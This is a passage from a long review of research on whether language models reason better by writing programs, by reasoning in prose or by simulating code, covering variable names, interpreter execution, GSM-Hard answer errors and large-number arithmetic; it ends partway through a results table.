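*What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (2025) reports that solved examples help mainly when their names give meaningful and reliable descriptions. Good names are both informative and familiar, however, so the result doesn't show which property helps. Which names are familiar also depends on the kind of program. Programs for coding contests tend to use short names like `dp` and `count`, and long descriptive names may distract the model there.

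*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) offers weak evidence that familiarity matters. In one test, models had to infer a variable's type from code that determined the answer. Changing the variable's name had only small effects. The one statistically significant difference was that GPT-4o-mini did 5.4 points better with a misleading name than with an anonymous one. A misleading name doesn't help a model infer the type, but it does look like ordinary code. Names may matter more when a model writes a program from a word problem than when it reads one, as in this test.

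A more direct test is to train a model on meaningless names until they are familiar. Jie, Luong and colleagues (2023) did this in *Design of Chain-of-Thought in Math Problem Solving* with Galactica, a model trained on scientific text and code. They trained separate versions to answer in prose, programs with meaningful names, programs with names like `v1` and `v2`, and programs with those same `v1`-style names plus comments. They tried each program style in both Python and Wolfram Language, and ran every program to get its answer. The scores here are for Python.

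| Format | GSM8K, 6.7 billion parameters | GSM8K, 30 billion | SVAMP, 6.7 billion | SVAMP, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 41.0 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 70.1 |
| Meaningless names | 56.3 | 65.8 | 59.1 | 73.9 |
| Meaningless names with comments | 56.5 | 68.7 | 62.3 | 78.2 |
| Meaningful names | 57.1 | 68.3 | 69.3 | 80.4 |

After training, programs with meaningless names beat prose on GSM8K by 15.3 points in the smaller model and 8.4 in the larger one. Meaningful names added only 0.8 and 2.5 points. This reverses the 2022 result and suggests that much of Codex's loss on GSM8K came from imitating an unfamiliar style from only a few examples.

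The SVAMP results are harder to explain. Meaningful names added 10.2 points in the smaller model and 6.5 in the larger one, although they had made little difference for Codex on the same benchmark. Chen and colleagues' idea that names matter more when there are more variables doesn't explain this, since SVAMP problems are the shorter ones. Part of the difference may come from the training solutions. Jie and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the programs with meaningful names separately from the commented ones, then deleted the comments from the latter to make the version with neither meaningful names nor comments. Only the comparison with and without comments therefore uses otherwise identical programs. In that comparison, comments added 3.2 and 4.3 points on SVAMP.

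### Names and variety

Meaningful names mattered more when Jie and colleagues used majority voting. On GSM8K, voting raised the larger model's score from 57.4 to 69.8 with prose and from 68.3 to 72.3 with meaningfully named programs. Programs with meaningless names rose only from 65.8 to 67.0, which put them behind prose.

The reason seems to be that programs with names like `v1` vary less from one attempt to the next, as Jie and colleagues conclude. With 100 attempts at each GSM8K problem, the larger model got at least one right answer on 94.3% of problems in prose, 91.0% in programs with meaningful names and 82.6% in programs with meaningless ones. If the model misunderstands a problem in one program with meaningless names, it will probably do so in most of the others, and voting won't help.

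Meaningful names help even more when a second model, which Jie and colleagues trained to recognize correct solutions, chooses among the answers. This selection raised the smaller model's GSM8K score to 72.4 with meaningful names and 63.6 without them, a gap of 8.8 points. With a single answer, the gap was 0.8 points. So the value of meaningful names depends partly on how many attempts the model gets.

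### When a comment comes too late

Jie and colleagues also prompted GPT-3.5 without training it. On GSM8K, it scored 75.3% in prose, 78.0% in Python with meaningful names, and 72.4% in Python with comments but meaningless names. The commented version scored 2.9 points below prose here, but it beat prose by several points in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

The position of the comments may be responsible. Gao and colleagues put each comment on the line above the code it describes, so the model describes the total cost before it writes `d = b * c`. Jie and colleagues put the comment at the end of the same line. A model writes from left to right, so it has already chosen the expression when it writes that comment, and the comment could only help with later lines. The models and examples differ too, so this is only a guess, but it would be easy to test by moving the comments.

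### How much structure helps

If breaking a solution into steps is good, a more elaborate program might be better still. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Program-of-Thought Works for Reasoning?*, tested this by scoring programs for complexity. One part of their score reflects the size and depth of the program's syntax tree, which shows how its expressions nest. The other part multiplies the number of independent paths through the program by a difficulty measure:

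D = (n₁ / 2) × (N₂ / n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of different operators, N₂ is the total number of operands (the values and variables they act on), and n₂ is the number of different operands. The five-line bagel program has 3 different operators, counting the equals sign, and 12 operands, of which 8 are different, so D = 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The single expression has 2 different operators and 3 different operands, so D = 1. Renaming `money_spent` to `d` doesn't change D, so D measures structure separately from names.

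Bi and colleagues had ChatGPT write over 60,000 problems with program solutions, sorted them into low, medium and high complexity, and trained LLaMA models on 1,700 from each group. The low group was mostly plain text with little programming, and the high group was mostly function definitions and complicated conditions. Medium complexity gave the best results on GSM8K, SVAMP and two similar benchmarks, but the differences became very small in the largest model (65 billion parameters).

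This suggests that a moderate amount of structure is best for smaller models. However, the three groups contained different problems, and harder problems tend to have more complicated programs. The models may have learned less from the high-complexity group because its problems were too hard. Writing programs at three levels of complexity for the same problems would have avoided this.

In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered the same code in different ways and trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on it. Disrupting the code's structure, for instance by removing all the spacing, hurt math scores more than renaming variables or scrambling comments. But they were studying what models learn from code in general, and the models answered the math questions without an interpreter.

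### Newer models

Repeating the 2022 experiments on GSM8K would no longer show much. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a thousand test items based on GSM8K problems. The model got 97.9% right in prose and 97.2% with programs that had meaningful names, so there was no gain to attribute to names or separate steps. Kutakh says that most of the explanation in programs at this level comes from their names, but didn't test programs without meaningful names.

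Splitting a problem into steps has also become routine. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) examined how several models work when they can run code. All of them broke problems into smaller goals, whether they performed well or badly, so steps may still be necessary but no longer distinguish good solvers from bad ones. The stronger models more often checked intermediate results, revised failed attempts and worked backward from the goal.

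Unfamiliar notation is less of an obstacle than it was, at least for larger models. After Liu and Ran trained Qwen3-8B on Python and Lean, it solved 16 of the 500 test problems only in Python and 14 only in Lean, a difference well within chance. Without that training, and with one example in the prompt, 99.6% of the model's Lean programs ran successfully, compared with 72.6% for the version with 0.6 billion parameters. A current model might therefore handle single-letter variable names much better than Codex did.

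The closest recent parallel to the naming experiment uses logic puzzles. In *Making LLMs Reason?*, Beiser and Penz (2025) had GPT-4o-mini translate puzzles into a formal language for a solver, which did all the deduction. They argue that the model should write something like `Rains → WetStreet` instead of `p1 → p2`, although the solver treats the two alike. Accuracy differed by up to 53 points between settings that varied both the formal language and the amount of context in the examples, so names alone can't account for the whole difference. But the result shows how much the way a model writes a problem down can matter, even when an exact tool does the deduction.

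## Does writing a program help when nothing runs it?

Writing a program that nothing runs helps very little on average. When models have to work out the results of their own programs, they do about as well as when they reason in prose on some benchmarks, and much worse on GSM8K. In the largest controlled test, which covered 40 algorithmic tasks, simulating the programs and reasoning in prose scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other, while running the same programs in Python added about 31 points. The tasks where an unexecuted program does help mostly involve more logic than calculation.

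Removing the interpreter is meant to isolate the effect of program structure, which the naming experiments could not do. But the model then has to execute the program itself, and its mistakes can hide any benefit from the structure.

### Stating the answer straight after the code

Gao and colleagues tried this with Codex in 2022. They kept their usual example programs but added the answer as a last line. One example is about Shawn, who has five toys and gets two more from each of his parents. It looks roughly like this:

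```
toys = 5
from_mom = 2
from_dad = 2
received = from_mom + from_dad
total = toys + received
answer = 9
```

When Codex wrote a program and then gave the answer without running it, it solved 23.2% of GSM8K problems. It solved 65.6% when it reasoned in prose and 72.0% when Python ran its programs. It solved 19.7% with no reasoning, so writing a program first added only 3.5 points. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of their method's benefit depends on the interpreter.

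The test is unfair to code, however, because the program leaves out intermediate results. The number of toys Shawn received, 4, never appears in it, so the model has to write 9 without having written 4. In prose, it would write that he got 4 more toys and then that 5 + 4 = 9, putting each result in the text before the next step uses it. With code, the model would have to do all the calculations in an eight-step problem while producing a single number. That is nearly the same task as answering with no reasoning, which probably explains why the two scores are so close.

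The 23.2% is therefore weak evidence about program form, but it does show that a correct formulation helps little when the model can't write down its working. If about 72% of these programs were right, as in the main experiment, Codex gave the correct result for at most a third of them.

### Writing out the values line by line

A fairer test lets the model record each value as it goes. In *Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024), the model writes the program's state (the current values of its variables) after every line. In the tennis ball problem, the model writes `{balls = 5}` after `balls = 5`, and `{balls = 11}` after `balls += 2 * 3`.

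In their main method, Python runs every line it can, and the model predicts the result of the rest, such as a call to an undefined function `is_fruit`. To see what each part contributed, they also tested versions in which Python alone or the model alone handled every line. The GSM8K scores are percentages.

| Method | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Answer only, no reasoning | 16 |
| Program, then the model states the answer | 22 |
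| Program, then the model writes the state line by line | 45 |
| Prose | 63 |
| Program run by Python | 71 |

The model here was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI text model, not Codex. Li and colleagues used it unless they stated otherwise, and their scores are consistent with those of Gao and colleagues, who got 65.3% from the same model in prose and 69.8% with executed programs.

The 22% closely matches the earlier 23.2%. Writing out the intermediate values doubled it to 45%, which confirms that their absence was a large part of the problem. But that is still 18 points below prose, even though 71% of the programs gave the right answer when Python ran them.

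The 18-point loss cannot be attributed to program form alone, because prose and simulated execution also differ in when the model calculates. In prose, the model calculates each step before moving to the next. In Li and colleagues' test, it writes the whole program first and then works out the values from the top, so it must follow the code as well as do the arithmetic. A better comparison would have the model write each value as soon as it finishes a line, for instance `spent = 5 * 3  # 15`, so that only the notation would differ from prose. None of these experiments includes that version.

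### Tasks where simulated code beats prose

Li and colleagues ran the same comparison on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks chosen because they were difficult for language models. On average, text-davinci-003 scored 72% when it reasoned in prose and 63% when it traced its programs line by line, though each method did much better than the other on some tasks.

| Task | Prose | Simulated, answer only | Simulated, line by line | Python |
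|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | 48 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| Counting objects | 82 | 50 | 57 | 98 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 72 | 24 | 71 | 96 |
| Putting objects in order from clues | 66 | 58 | 79 | 0 |
| Working out when a person was free | 60 | 99 | 93 | 93 |

Simulation failed completely on multi-step arithmetic, where a typical question is a nested expression with negative numbers. A program for such a question is little more than the expression, so it gives the model no smaller steps. Writing out the state helped enormously on swapped objects, as one would expect when the whole task is to remember who holds what.

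The last two rows are the best evidence in *Chain of Code* for a structural benefit. Python scored 0% on the ordering task because the programs call undefined functions, such as one that generates the full order from the clues. These programs can help only by organizing the problem, and the model still scored 13 points higher with them than with prose. On the last task it scored 33 points higher, or 39 if it skipped the state and answered directly.

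However, the 13-point advantage on the ordering task could come from the choice of examples. Li and colleagues had three people each write examples for the hybrid version of the method, and its score on that task ranged from 43% to 64% depending on who wrote them.

Stronger models lose less accuracy when they simulate running their code instead of reasoning in prose. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 56% on BIG-Bench Hard in prose and 45% when it simulated its code. GPT-4 scored 78% in prose, 75% when it simulated its code, and 82% when it could use Python.

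### One program, run two ways

Simulated execution was a side question in the earlier papers, but Tong and colleagues built their experiment around it. Each model answers every problem in three ways:

1. In prose, under instructions never to use code.
2. By writing a Python program, reasoning through what it would do, and giving the answer.
3. By writing a program that Python then runs.

The second and third use the same program. The first two prompts are as similar as the experimenters could make them, except that the second tells the model to write and simulate code. The model can write intermediate values in both, which avoids the flaw in the 2022 test.

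The 40 tasks cover arithmetic, sorting, searching text, geometry, finding routes through networks, and optimization. They come from the benchmarks CLRS-30 and NP-Hard-Eval and from a set written for the experiment. For many tasks, the experimenters could adjust the difficulty, for example by adding digits to the numbers. Testing six models on 1,113 problems with three random seeds gave 20,034 comparisons.

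Prose scored 17.21%, simulated code 17.37% and executed code 48.84%. Simulated code scored 0.15 points higher than prose (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.61), a difference that could easily be chance. Executed code scored 31.47 points higher than simulated code (interval 29.20 to 33.71).

Because the second and third methods share a program, Tong and colleagues could also count how often one succeeded where the other failed. Python was right and the model wrong in 33.08% of cases, and the reverse happened in 1.61%. The difference between these is the 31.47-point gap. They write it as

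gap = P(C) × e − P(not C) × r

Here C means that the program gives the right answer when run, e is how often models get the wrong result when simulating their own correct programs, and r is how often they answer correctly although their program fails. P(C) is 48.84%, so e is 33.08 / 48.84, or about 68%.

One possible advantage of simulation is that the model might notice a mistake in its program or get past a line that would crash, but it seldom did. With 51.16% of programs failing, r is 1.61 / 51.16, or about 3%. Tong and colleagues note that even this is an upper limit on repairs, because the model may have ignored the program and answered from the question. About 70% of the failures were programs that ran and returned a wrong answer, and the rest were syntax errors, crashes and timeouts.

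### Which tasks produce the gap

Tong and colleagues group their tasks by how quickly the computation grows with the size of the input. The last column here gives each group's share of the total gain from execution, calculated from the paper's scores and problem counts.

| Tasks | Number of tasks | Problems | Prose | Simulated | Executed | Part of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3 | 180 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 | 20% |
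| Binary search | 1 | 35 | 22.4 | 28.6 | 32.9 | under 1% |
| Linear time | 4 | 135 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 1% |
| Quadratic time | 16 | 297 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 38.9 | 24% |
| NP-hard | 6 | 360 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 | 54% |
| Ten other tasks | 10 | 106 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |

More than half of the gain comes from six optimization tasks, such as finding the shortest tour of several cities. These tasks are NP-hard, meaning no one knows a method that solves every case quickly. The programs could try huge numbers of combinations or use PuLP, an optimization library the experimenters had installed. The three arithmetic tasks, the only ones a calculator could do alone, account for only a fifth of the gain. The result is strong evidence that execution matters, but most of that execution goes far beyond arithmetic and anything in GSM8K.

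The ten tasks where every score is zero, even with Python, seem to have a problem in how they state the question or check the answer. They include sorting and scheduling, and all of these models can surely write a program that sorts a list. Leaving these tasks out would raise all three averages by about a tenth and change nothing else, since they make up less than 10% of the problems.

Prose scores are so low in most groups that a different format has little room to do worse. If the model can't fill in a large table in any notation, changing the notation won't matter. This objection applies less to the arithmetic tasks, where prose scored 46.2%, leaving room to move in either direction, and simulated code scored only a point higher.

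Poor simulation can hide better planning. If writing a program led the model to the right procedure more often, the simulated score would improve only when the model also traced the program correctly, which it did for about a third of its correct programs. The top of the confidence interval, 0.61 points, would therefore correspond to an improvement in planning of about 2 points. That is still small compared with 31 points, but the estimate assumes that models calculate about as reliably in prose as when they trace code, and on GSM8K in 2022 they were much more reliable in prose.

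### Differences between models

Execution helped all six models by at least 23 points, while the change of format made little difference to any of them.

| Model | Prose | Simulated | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 23.6 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5 | 18.1 | 51.8 |
| Codestral | 15.0 | 15.8 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.1 | 12.9 | 49.1 |
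| Mixtral 8x22B | 12.7 | 13.2 | 42.1 |

GPT-4o-mini scored 1.2 points lower with simulated code, a difference that is unlikely to be chance even after correcting for six comparisons. Codestral, a model built for programming, scored 0.8 points higher, but that difference is not statistically significant after the same correction.

Tong and colleagues also tried newer models on smaller samples. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in prose, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with executed code. The pattern was the same, but the gain from execution was much smaller. Another programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, scored 47.7% both in prose and with simulated code, and 56.0% with execution.

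Claude Opus 4.6 seems to be an exception, but its scores can't settle whether program form helps a frontier model, because they leave out responses that the scoring software couldn't read. It scored 52.7% in prose, 73.4% with simulated code and 77.5% with executed code, which would attribute 20.7 points of the 24.8-point gain to program form. However, of 350 problems, the prose score covers 330, the simulated score 158 and the executed score 138. Counting every missing response as wrong would give 49.7%, 33.1% and 30.6%, which reverses the order. The true scores are probably somewhere in between.

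### Translating programs back into prose

If programs and prose contain the same useful information, a program translated into prose should help a model as much as prose reasoning it wrote itself. Tong and colleagues tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mixtral. They gave each model a question alone, with its own prose reasoning, or with a prose translation of its own program. Both kinds of reasoning raised accuracy, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

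The absence of a significant difference doesn't show that the prose and the translation are equally useful, and Haiku scored higher with the prose. In the main test, it scored 39.0% from the question alone, 56.5% with its own prose and 52.0% with the translation, so the translation gave about three-quarters of the prose's benefit. In a smaller test that varied the number of example translations in the prompt, the translation always scored lower than the prose, by 13.3 points with no examples and 5.7 points with five.

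Some of that shortfall must come from clumsy translation, since better prompting reduced it. Another likely cause is that prose reasoning includes numbers the model has already calculated. A program contains only the instructions for calculating them, so a translation of it would lack them too. The translation test is therefore a weaker version of the comparison between a program and worked prose, and it can't show whether writing in code helps a model produce a better procedure.

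### A mathematical argument that code is no worse

Tong and colleagues support their result with a simple linear model that treats every written solution as two lists of numbers, B and U. B represents the core that determines the answer. For a problem solved by filling in a table, the core would be the rule for each cell, the starting values and the cell the question asks about. U represents surface detail that doesn't affect the answer, such as formatting or wording.

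The argument depends on three assumptions:

1. Prose and code contain the same core, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of its entries plus random error.
2. Once the core is fixed, the surface detail of code averages out to zero and carries no information about the answer.
3. The surface detail of prose is that of code plus extra random variation, written U_prose = U_code + η, where η also averages zero.

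A predictor then reads a solution and estimates the answer as aᵀB + vᵀU, where a and v are lists of weights. Its average squared error is

error = (error from the core) + vᵀΣv

where Σ describes how much the surface detail varies. The first term is identical for prose and code. The second can only be larger for prose, because prose has the extra variation η. So for any choice of weights, the predictor does at least as well with code.

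In the simplest case, U is a single number, and the second term is v² times its variance. Suppose the variance is 1 in code and 4 in prose. A predictor that gives surface detail a weight of v = 0.5 adds 0.25 to its error with code and 1 with prose. A predictor that ignores surface detail has v = 0, so the format makes no difference.

Gao and colleagues found an example of this extra variation in 20 solutions about rows of colored objects. The prose described the rightmost object as the fifth, third or last item, depending on the row, while the programs nearly always used `objects[-1]`. Codex typically assigned high probability to list operations like this one, and often assigned lower probability to the numbers and positions in prose.

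The mathematics is sound, but the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, since prose modeled as code plus noise can't be better than code. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may fail when code leaves out something relevant or when natural language carries a useful signal. For example, variable names count as irrelevant surface detail in this model, but replacing them with single letters lowered Codex's GSM8K score by more than 11 points.

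The argument also concerns reading a finished solution, whereas the practical question is what happens while the model writes one. It implies only that code will do no worse. Better results for code would have fitted the theory equally well, so the near-tie in the experiment does not specifically confirm it.

### A benchmark of data structures

*Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with different problems. In its benchmark, models must carry out operations on data structures, the standard ways programs organize information. For example, a model might have to list what is left in a queue after a series of arrivals and departures.

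In one part of their study, He and colleagues gave six models seven types of problem and compared the usual prompt with two others. The first told the model to write code and then reason through its execution. The second asked only for code, which Python ran. The average score across the six models was 51% with the usual prompt, 51% with simulated code and 73% with executed code. The researchers conclude that models can't reliably reason about the code they write.

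For some of the models, though, the usual prompt was a poor stand-in for prose reasoning because it didn't ask for any working. On hash maps, which store values under keys, GPT-4.1 scored 19% with the usual prompt and 9% when it simulated code. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score to 99% on what appear to be the same problems. For heaps, another data structure, the corresponding scores were 58%, 53% and 96%. Simulated code did far worse than step-by-step prose in both cases, perhaps because the model didn't write out the structure after every operation.

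The three models that He and colleagues class as reasoning models give a better comparison, since they work through a problem before answering anyway. When they simulated code, o4-mini's average rose from 73% to 75%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 55% to 53%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed at 55%. Scores on individual problem types changed much more. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 19% to 53% on graphs of points in space but fell from 58% to 13% on hash maps. Simulating code may well help on some problems, but the gains and losses roughly cancel across this set.

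### Training models to trace programs

Models can be trained to simulate a program's execution. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), researchers ran many Python functions and recorded the values of their variables at each line. A language model turned these records into plain-English explanations, and the researchers discarded any in which it predicted the wrong output. This left about 80 million explanations for general functions and 115,000 for solutions to programming contests. They trained models on the explanations, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions of a program's output.

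Training like this should narrow the gap between simulated and executed code without changing the form of the programs, so it is hard to treat a simulated score as a pure measure of structure. A model that traces code badly will make program form look harmful, as text-davinci-003 did on GSM8K, while perfect tracing would make simulated scores match those from running the code in Python.

### Rewriting the question as code

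The methods discussed so far write the solution as a program, but the question can also be rewritten as one. *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs* (2024) describes a method in which the model converts a problem into code and then answers from that code, which is never run. The original text stays in the code as comments, so the conversion adds structure without removing any of the wording.

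The problems involve conditional reasoning. For example, a benefit might go to anyone over 65 who lives alone, unless they own a second home. A code version would store each condition in a named variable and state the rule as an `if` statement. The problem requires no arithmetic, so a calculator wouldn't help, and the model has only a few values to track.

The paper reports that prompting with code made models much better at tracking the state of variables. This fits the *Chain of Code* results, where simulated programs did best on ordering clues and working out a schedule. Together, these results suggest that writing a program helps when the main difficulty is keeping track of conditions and relationships and the program is easy to trace. Most GSM8K word problems have few such conditions, so it would be risky to assume the same benefit there.

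### Learning from code without writing any

Program form might also help during training. Waheed and colleagues trained models from five families 3,331 times on different versions of their data. Across 14 base models, training on code or on an equal mix of code and prose gave the best result on 86% of the math and code-understanding tasks.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code, because the code set's questions came from programming exercises and the prose set's from general instructions. A better test in the same study kept the content fixed by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the programming solutions as pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), flowcharts, or numbered steps in plain English. On tasks other than writing code, pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real programs or better, while the numbered steps generally did worst.

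So the benefit seems to come from laying out steps and branches explicitly, not from the exact syntax an interpreter needs. Waheed and colleagues found that structural changes do the most harm, but they count pseudocode and flowcharts as structural changes. Most of the damage must therefore come from other structural changes, such as deleting all the spacing.

If a model has learned from the programs in its training data how to organize its reasoning, it can do the same in prose. A comparison between prose and simulated code would then show little difference, even if the model had learned a lot about solving problems from code.

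## Does the interpreter help with hard sums or with keeping track of many steps?

The interpreter helps with both, though mostly on different problems. When the numbers in a word problem get longer but the steps stay the same, the accuracy of prose reasoning falls sharply while that of programs hardly changes, so most of the growing gap must come from exact arithmetic. Programs also beat prose by 9 to 24 points on tasks such as updating a list of penguins, which require almost no calculation. A good calculator could probably match the interpreter on long numbers but would help little on tasks like these.

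### Larger numbers in the same problems

GSM8K problems mostly contain small numbers, which may be one reason a calculator added so little to Codex's score. Gao and colleagues made a version called GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each test problem with a random integer of up to seven digits, which makes the arithmetic harder without changing the steps. For example, Olivia might have $15,687 instead of $23 before she buys her bagels.

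| Method (Codex) | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no reasoning | 19.7 | 5.0 |
| Prose | 65.6 | 23.1 |
| Program | 72.0 | 61.2 |

The score fell 42.5 points with prose and 10.8 with programs, so the program's lead grew from 6.4 points to 38.1. The paper also gives the prose score as 20.1 and 23.3 in other places, but these differences are small compared with the gap. Chen and colleagues scored 61.8 with their version of the method.

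Large numbers could make prose reasoning less accurate by making the sums harder or by confusing the model about which steps to take. To find out which, Gao and colleagues compared Codex's prose reasoning on 25 problems with the original numbers and with larger ones. They judged the reasoning nearly identical in 16 and concluded that the main cause was bad arithmetic. In one of the 16, a bag costs $3,921,772.0722 before a 5% discount. Codex correctly chose to take 95% of the price, but its answer was about $5,000 off.

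The check is weaker than it sounds. It covers only 25 problems, so the true proportion could be anywhere from about 45% to 80%. The judging also seems generous. In a problem about contact lenses, with the original number, Codex doubled the price for two boxes but left out the discount. With the larger number, it applied the discount but did not double the price. Gao and colleagues counted these as identical. They counted another problem as different, and there the larger number seems to have caused the error. The model should have taken $2 off each of 3 baskets, but it took $2 off 18 times, and 18 was the price of a basket.

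They also tried giving Codex prose examples with large numbers, in case the usual examples hadn't prepared it for them. The score rose only from 23.3 to 23.8. One would expect this if arithmetic is the problem, because a few examples can't teach a model to multiply, even if they show it which numbers to multiply.

Neither founding paper tested prose with a calculator on GSM-Hard, but its score can be roughly estimated. Programs already have exact arithmetic, so something else must cause their 15% relative drop from GSM8K to GSM-Hard. If prose with a perfect calculator also dropped by 15%, it would score about 56% and recover roughly 85% of the program's gain. On GSM8K, the crude calculator recovered about a quarter to a third of the gain.

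### Errors in the answer key

Gao and colleagues used their own method, PAL, to work out most of the new answers. For the 71% of GSM8K problems that PAL had already solved, they put the larger number into its program and ran it. For most of the others, they sampled more programs until one solved the original problem, then did the same with that program. They worked out the last 50 answers by hand.

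This favors programs, because a wrong program can solve the original problem by luck. Suppose a problem calls for 2 + 2 and the program computes `2 * 2`, which also gives 4. If 5,000 then replaces one of the 2s, the program gives 10,000, and this becomes the official answer instead of 5,002. Codex might well write the same program during the test and be marked correct, while correct reasoning in prose would be marked wrong. Gao and colleagues read 25 of the programs and found no such errors, so they may be rare.

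Random numbers also make some GSM-Hard problems impossible. In one, a bumper car rink has 75 cars, 9,318,738 of them red, and the task is to find how many are yellow. Liao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *MARIO*, point out that a program will return a negative number of cars, but a model that checks its answer against common sense may reject that answer, or round a fractional answer to a whole number. Their model, which mixes text and code, scored 2.5 points below ToRA-Code, a more code-centered model, on GSM8K and 6.0 points below it on GSM-Hard. They advise against using GSM-Hard until someone fixes it.

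A second audit found many wrong official answers in GSM-Hard. In *An Empirical Study of Data Ability Boundary in LLMs' Math Reasoning*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write solutions containing programs. It scored 70.3% on GSM8K and 54.8% on GSM-Hard, and the GSM-Hard score rose to 63.3% when they graded the unrounded results of its calculations. They read the first 50 problems it had missed and found that the official answer was wrong in 25, because the program behind the answer still contained old numbers. They conclude that GSM-Hard "is not really hard", but they tested a model that runs its programs, so their evidence doesn't apply to arithmetic in prose.

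If those 50 problems are typical, about 18% of the official answers are wrong, so a perfect solver would score about 82%. Codex's 61.2% with programs would then be about 75% of the problems it could have got right, which is no worse than its score on GSM8K. Its 23.1% in prose would be about 28% of them. The errors could explain the whole drop for programs, but only a small part of the drop for prose.

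### Correcting the sums in finished prose

Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the check of 25 solutions on a much larger scale. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled them with numbers of six sizes, making 5,000 problems per size. They left out problems with division or fractions and made sure no quantity could become negative, which avoids the impossible answers in GSM-Hard.

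When a model's prose reasoning gave a wrong answer, GPT-4o translated it into Python, keeping any mistakes, and Python ran the code. If the code gave the right answer, the prose had failed only because of an arithmetic error or a miscopied number. Otherwise, the reasoning was wrong. The researchers checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 197. The method resembles the 2022 calculator script but doesn't rely on string matching.

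The table gives the percentage of problems with each type of error. "Small" means the numbers had as many digits as in the original problem.

| Model | Reasoning, small | Reasoning, seven digits | Calculation or copying, small | Calculation or copying, seven digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 38.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 16.4 |
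| WizardMath 7B | 8.1 | 19.1 | 4.1 | 42.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3 | 38.5 | 3.6 | 37.2 |

Both types of error became more common in almost every model, so large numbers confuse models as well as making the sums harder. But calculation and copying errors account for most of the increase, ranging from 70% of it in Gemma 2 2B to 96% in GPT-4o. Most of these are calculation errors. In samples of 100 answers to seven-digit problems, no model miscopied a number more than four times. A calculator can't fix a copying error, and neither can Python if the model miscopies the number into its program.

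The reasoning model o3-mini made at most two calculation errors on the 100 problems at each number size, even the largest. It wrote about twice as much for seven-digit numbers as for small ones, so it may have broken the sums into smaller pieces.

Even slightly larger numbers can matter. *GSM-Symbolic* contains 5,000 problems made by changing the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found that its numbers tend to be somewhat larger than the originals. They tested eight open models that did worse on the new problems. Larger numbers were linked to significantly lower accuracy in four models under the usual prose prompt, and in six and five models under two other prose prompts. When the models wrote programs for Python to run, the link was not significant in any of them.

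One of the eight models, gemma-2b, seemed to have trouble keeping track of quantities. The new problems were no longer significantly harder for it when it had to list the given quantities and the goal before writing its solution in prose. Structure may therefore help even without an interpreter, though this evidence comes from one small model.

Accuracy can drop even when the numbers don't get longer. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) also includes harder problems whose numbers are about as long as those in the main set. Models did much worse on them, and the paper argues that arithmetic is unlikely to be the reason.

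### Varying the digits and the steps separately

Liu and Ran built a benchmark called GSM-AB to separate the effect of long numbers from that of long solutions. It has 2,000 problems, 100 for each combination of three to six digits and two to six operations. On the 500 six-digit problems, Qwen3-8B scored 38.4% in prose and 95.0% in Python.

Each problem starts as a tree of additions, subtractions and multiplications. A tree with three operations might be

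(412 − 187) + (236 × 105) = 25,005

A language model turns the tree into a story, such as one about a warehouse that ships 187 of its 412 crates and then receives 236 loads of 105 crates each. An automatic check confirms that the story contains exactly the right numbers. A language model must then solve the story and get the same answer as the tree. Of the 196 new stories with six operations, only 95 passed both checks.

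Liu and Ran began with six-digit trees, then put shorter numbers into the same trees and had new stories written. They kept only trees that passed at every length. The six-digit version of this example could be (412,907 − 187,350) + (236,118 × 105,264), which needs the same three steps but has an eleven-digit product. If accuracy falls as the numbers get longer, the number of steps can't be the reason.

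Comparisons between problems with different numbers of operations are harder to interpret, because the stories also get more complicated as operations are added. The checks also remove stories that a strong model misreads, so problems that are hard to formulate are probably rarer here than in ordinary word problems, which would make arithmetic look more important.

Liu and Ran trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to answer the same questions in either prose or Lean programs, with matched settings. They summarize the results as slopes, the change in a model's score, in percentage points, for each extra digit or operation. The operation slopes cover only two to four operations because some prose scores are close to zero beyond that. The slope of the best-fitting line through three evenly spaced points is half the difference between the last and first values. The smallest model's Lean score fell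 from 86.5% with two operations to 44.0% with four, so its slope is (44.0 − 86.5) / 2, or about −21.3.

| Model | Lean's average lead | Prose, per digit | Lean, per digit | Prose, per operation | Lean, per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.5 | −4.1 | −2.8 | −19.4 | −21.3 |
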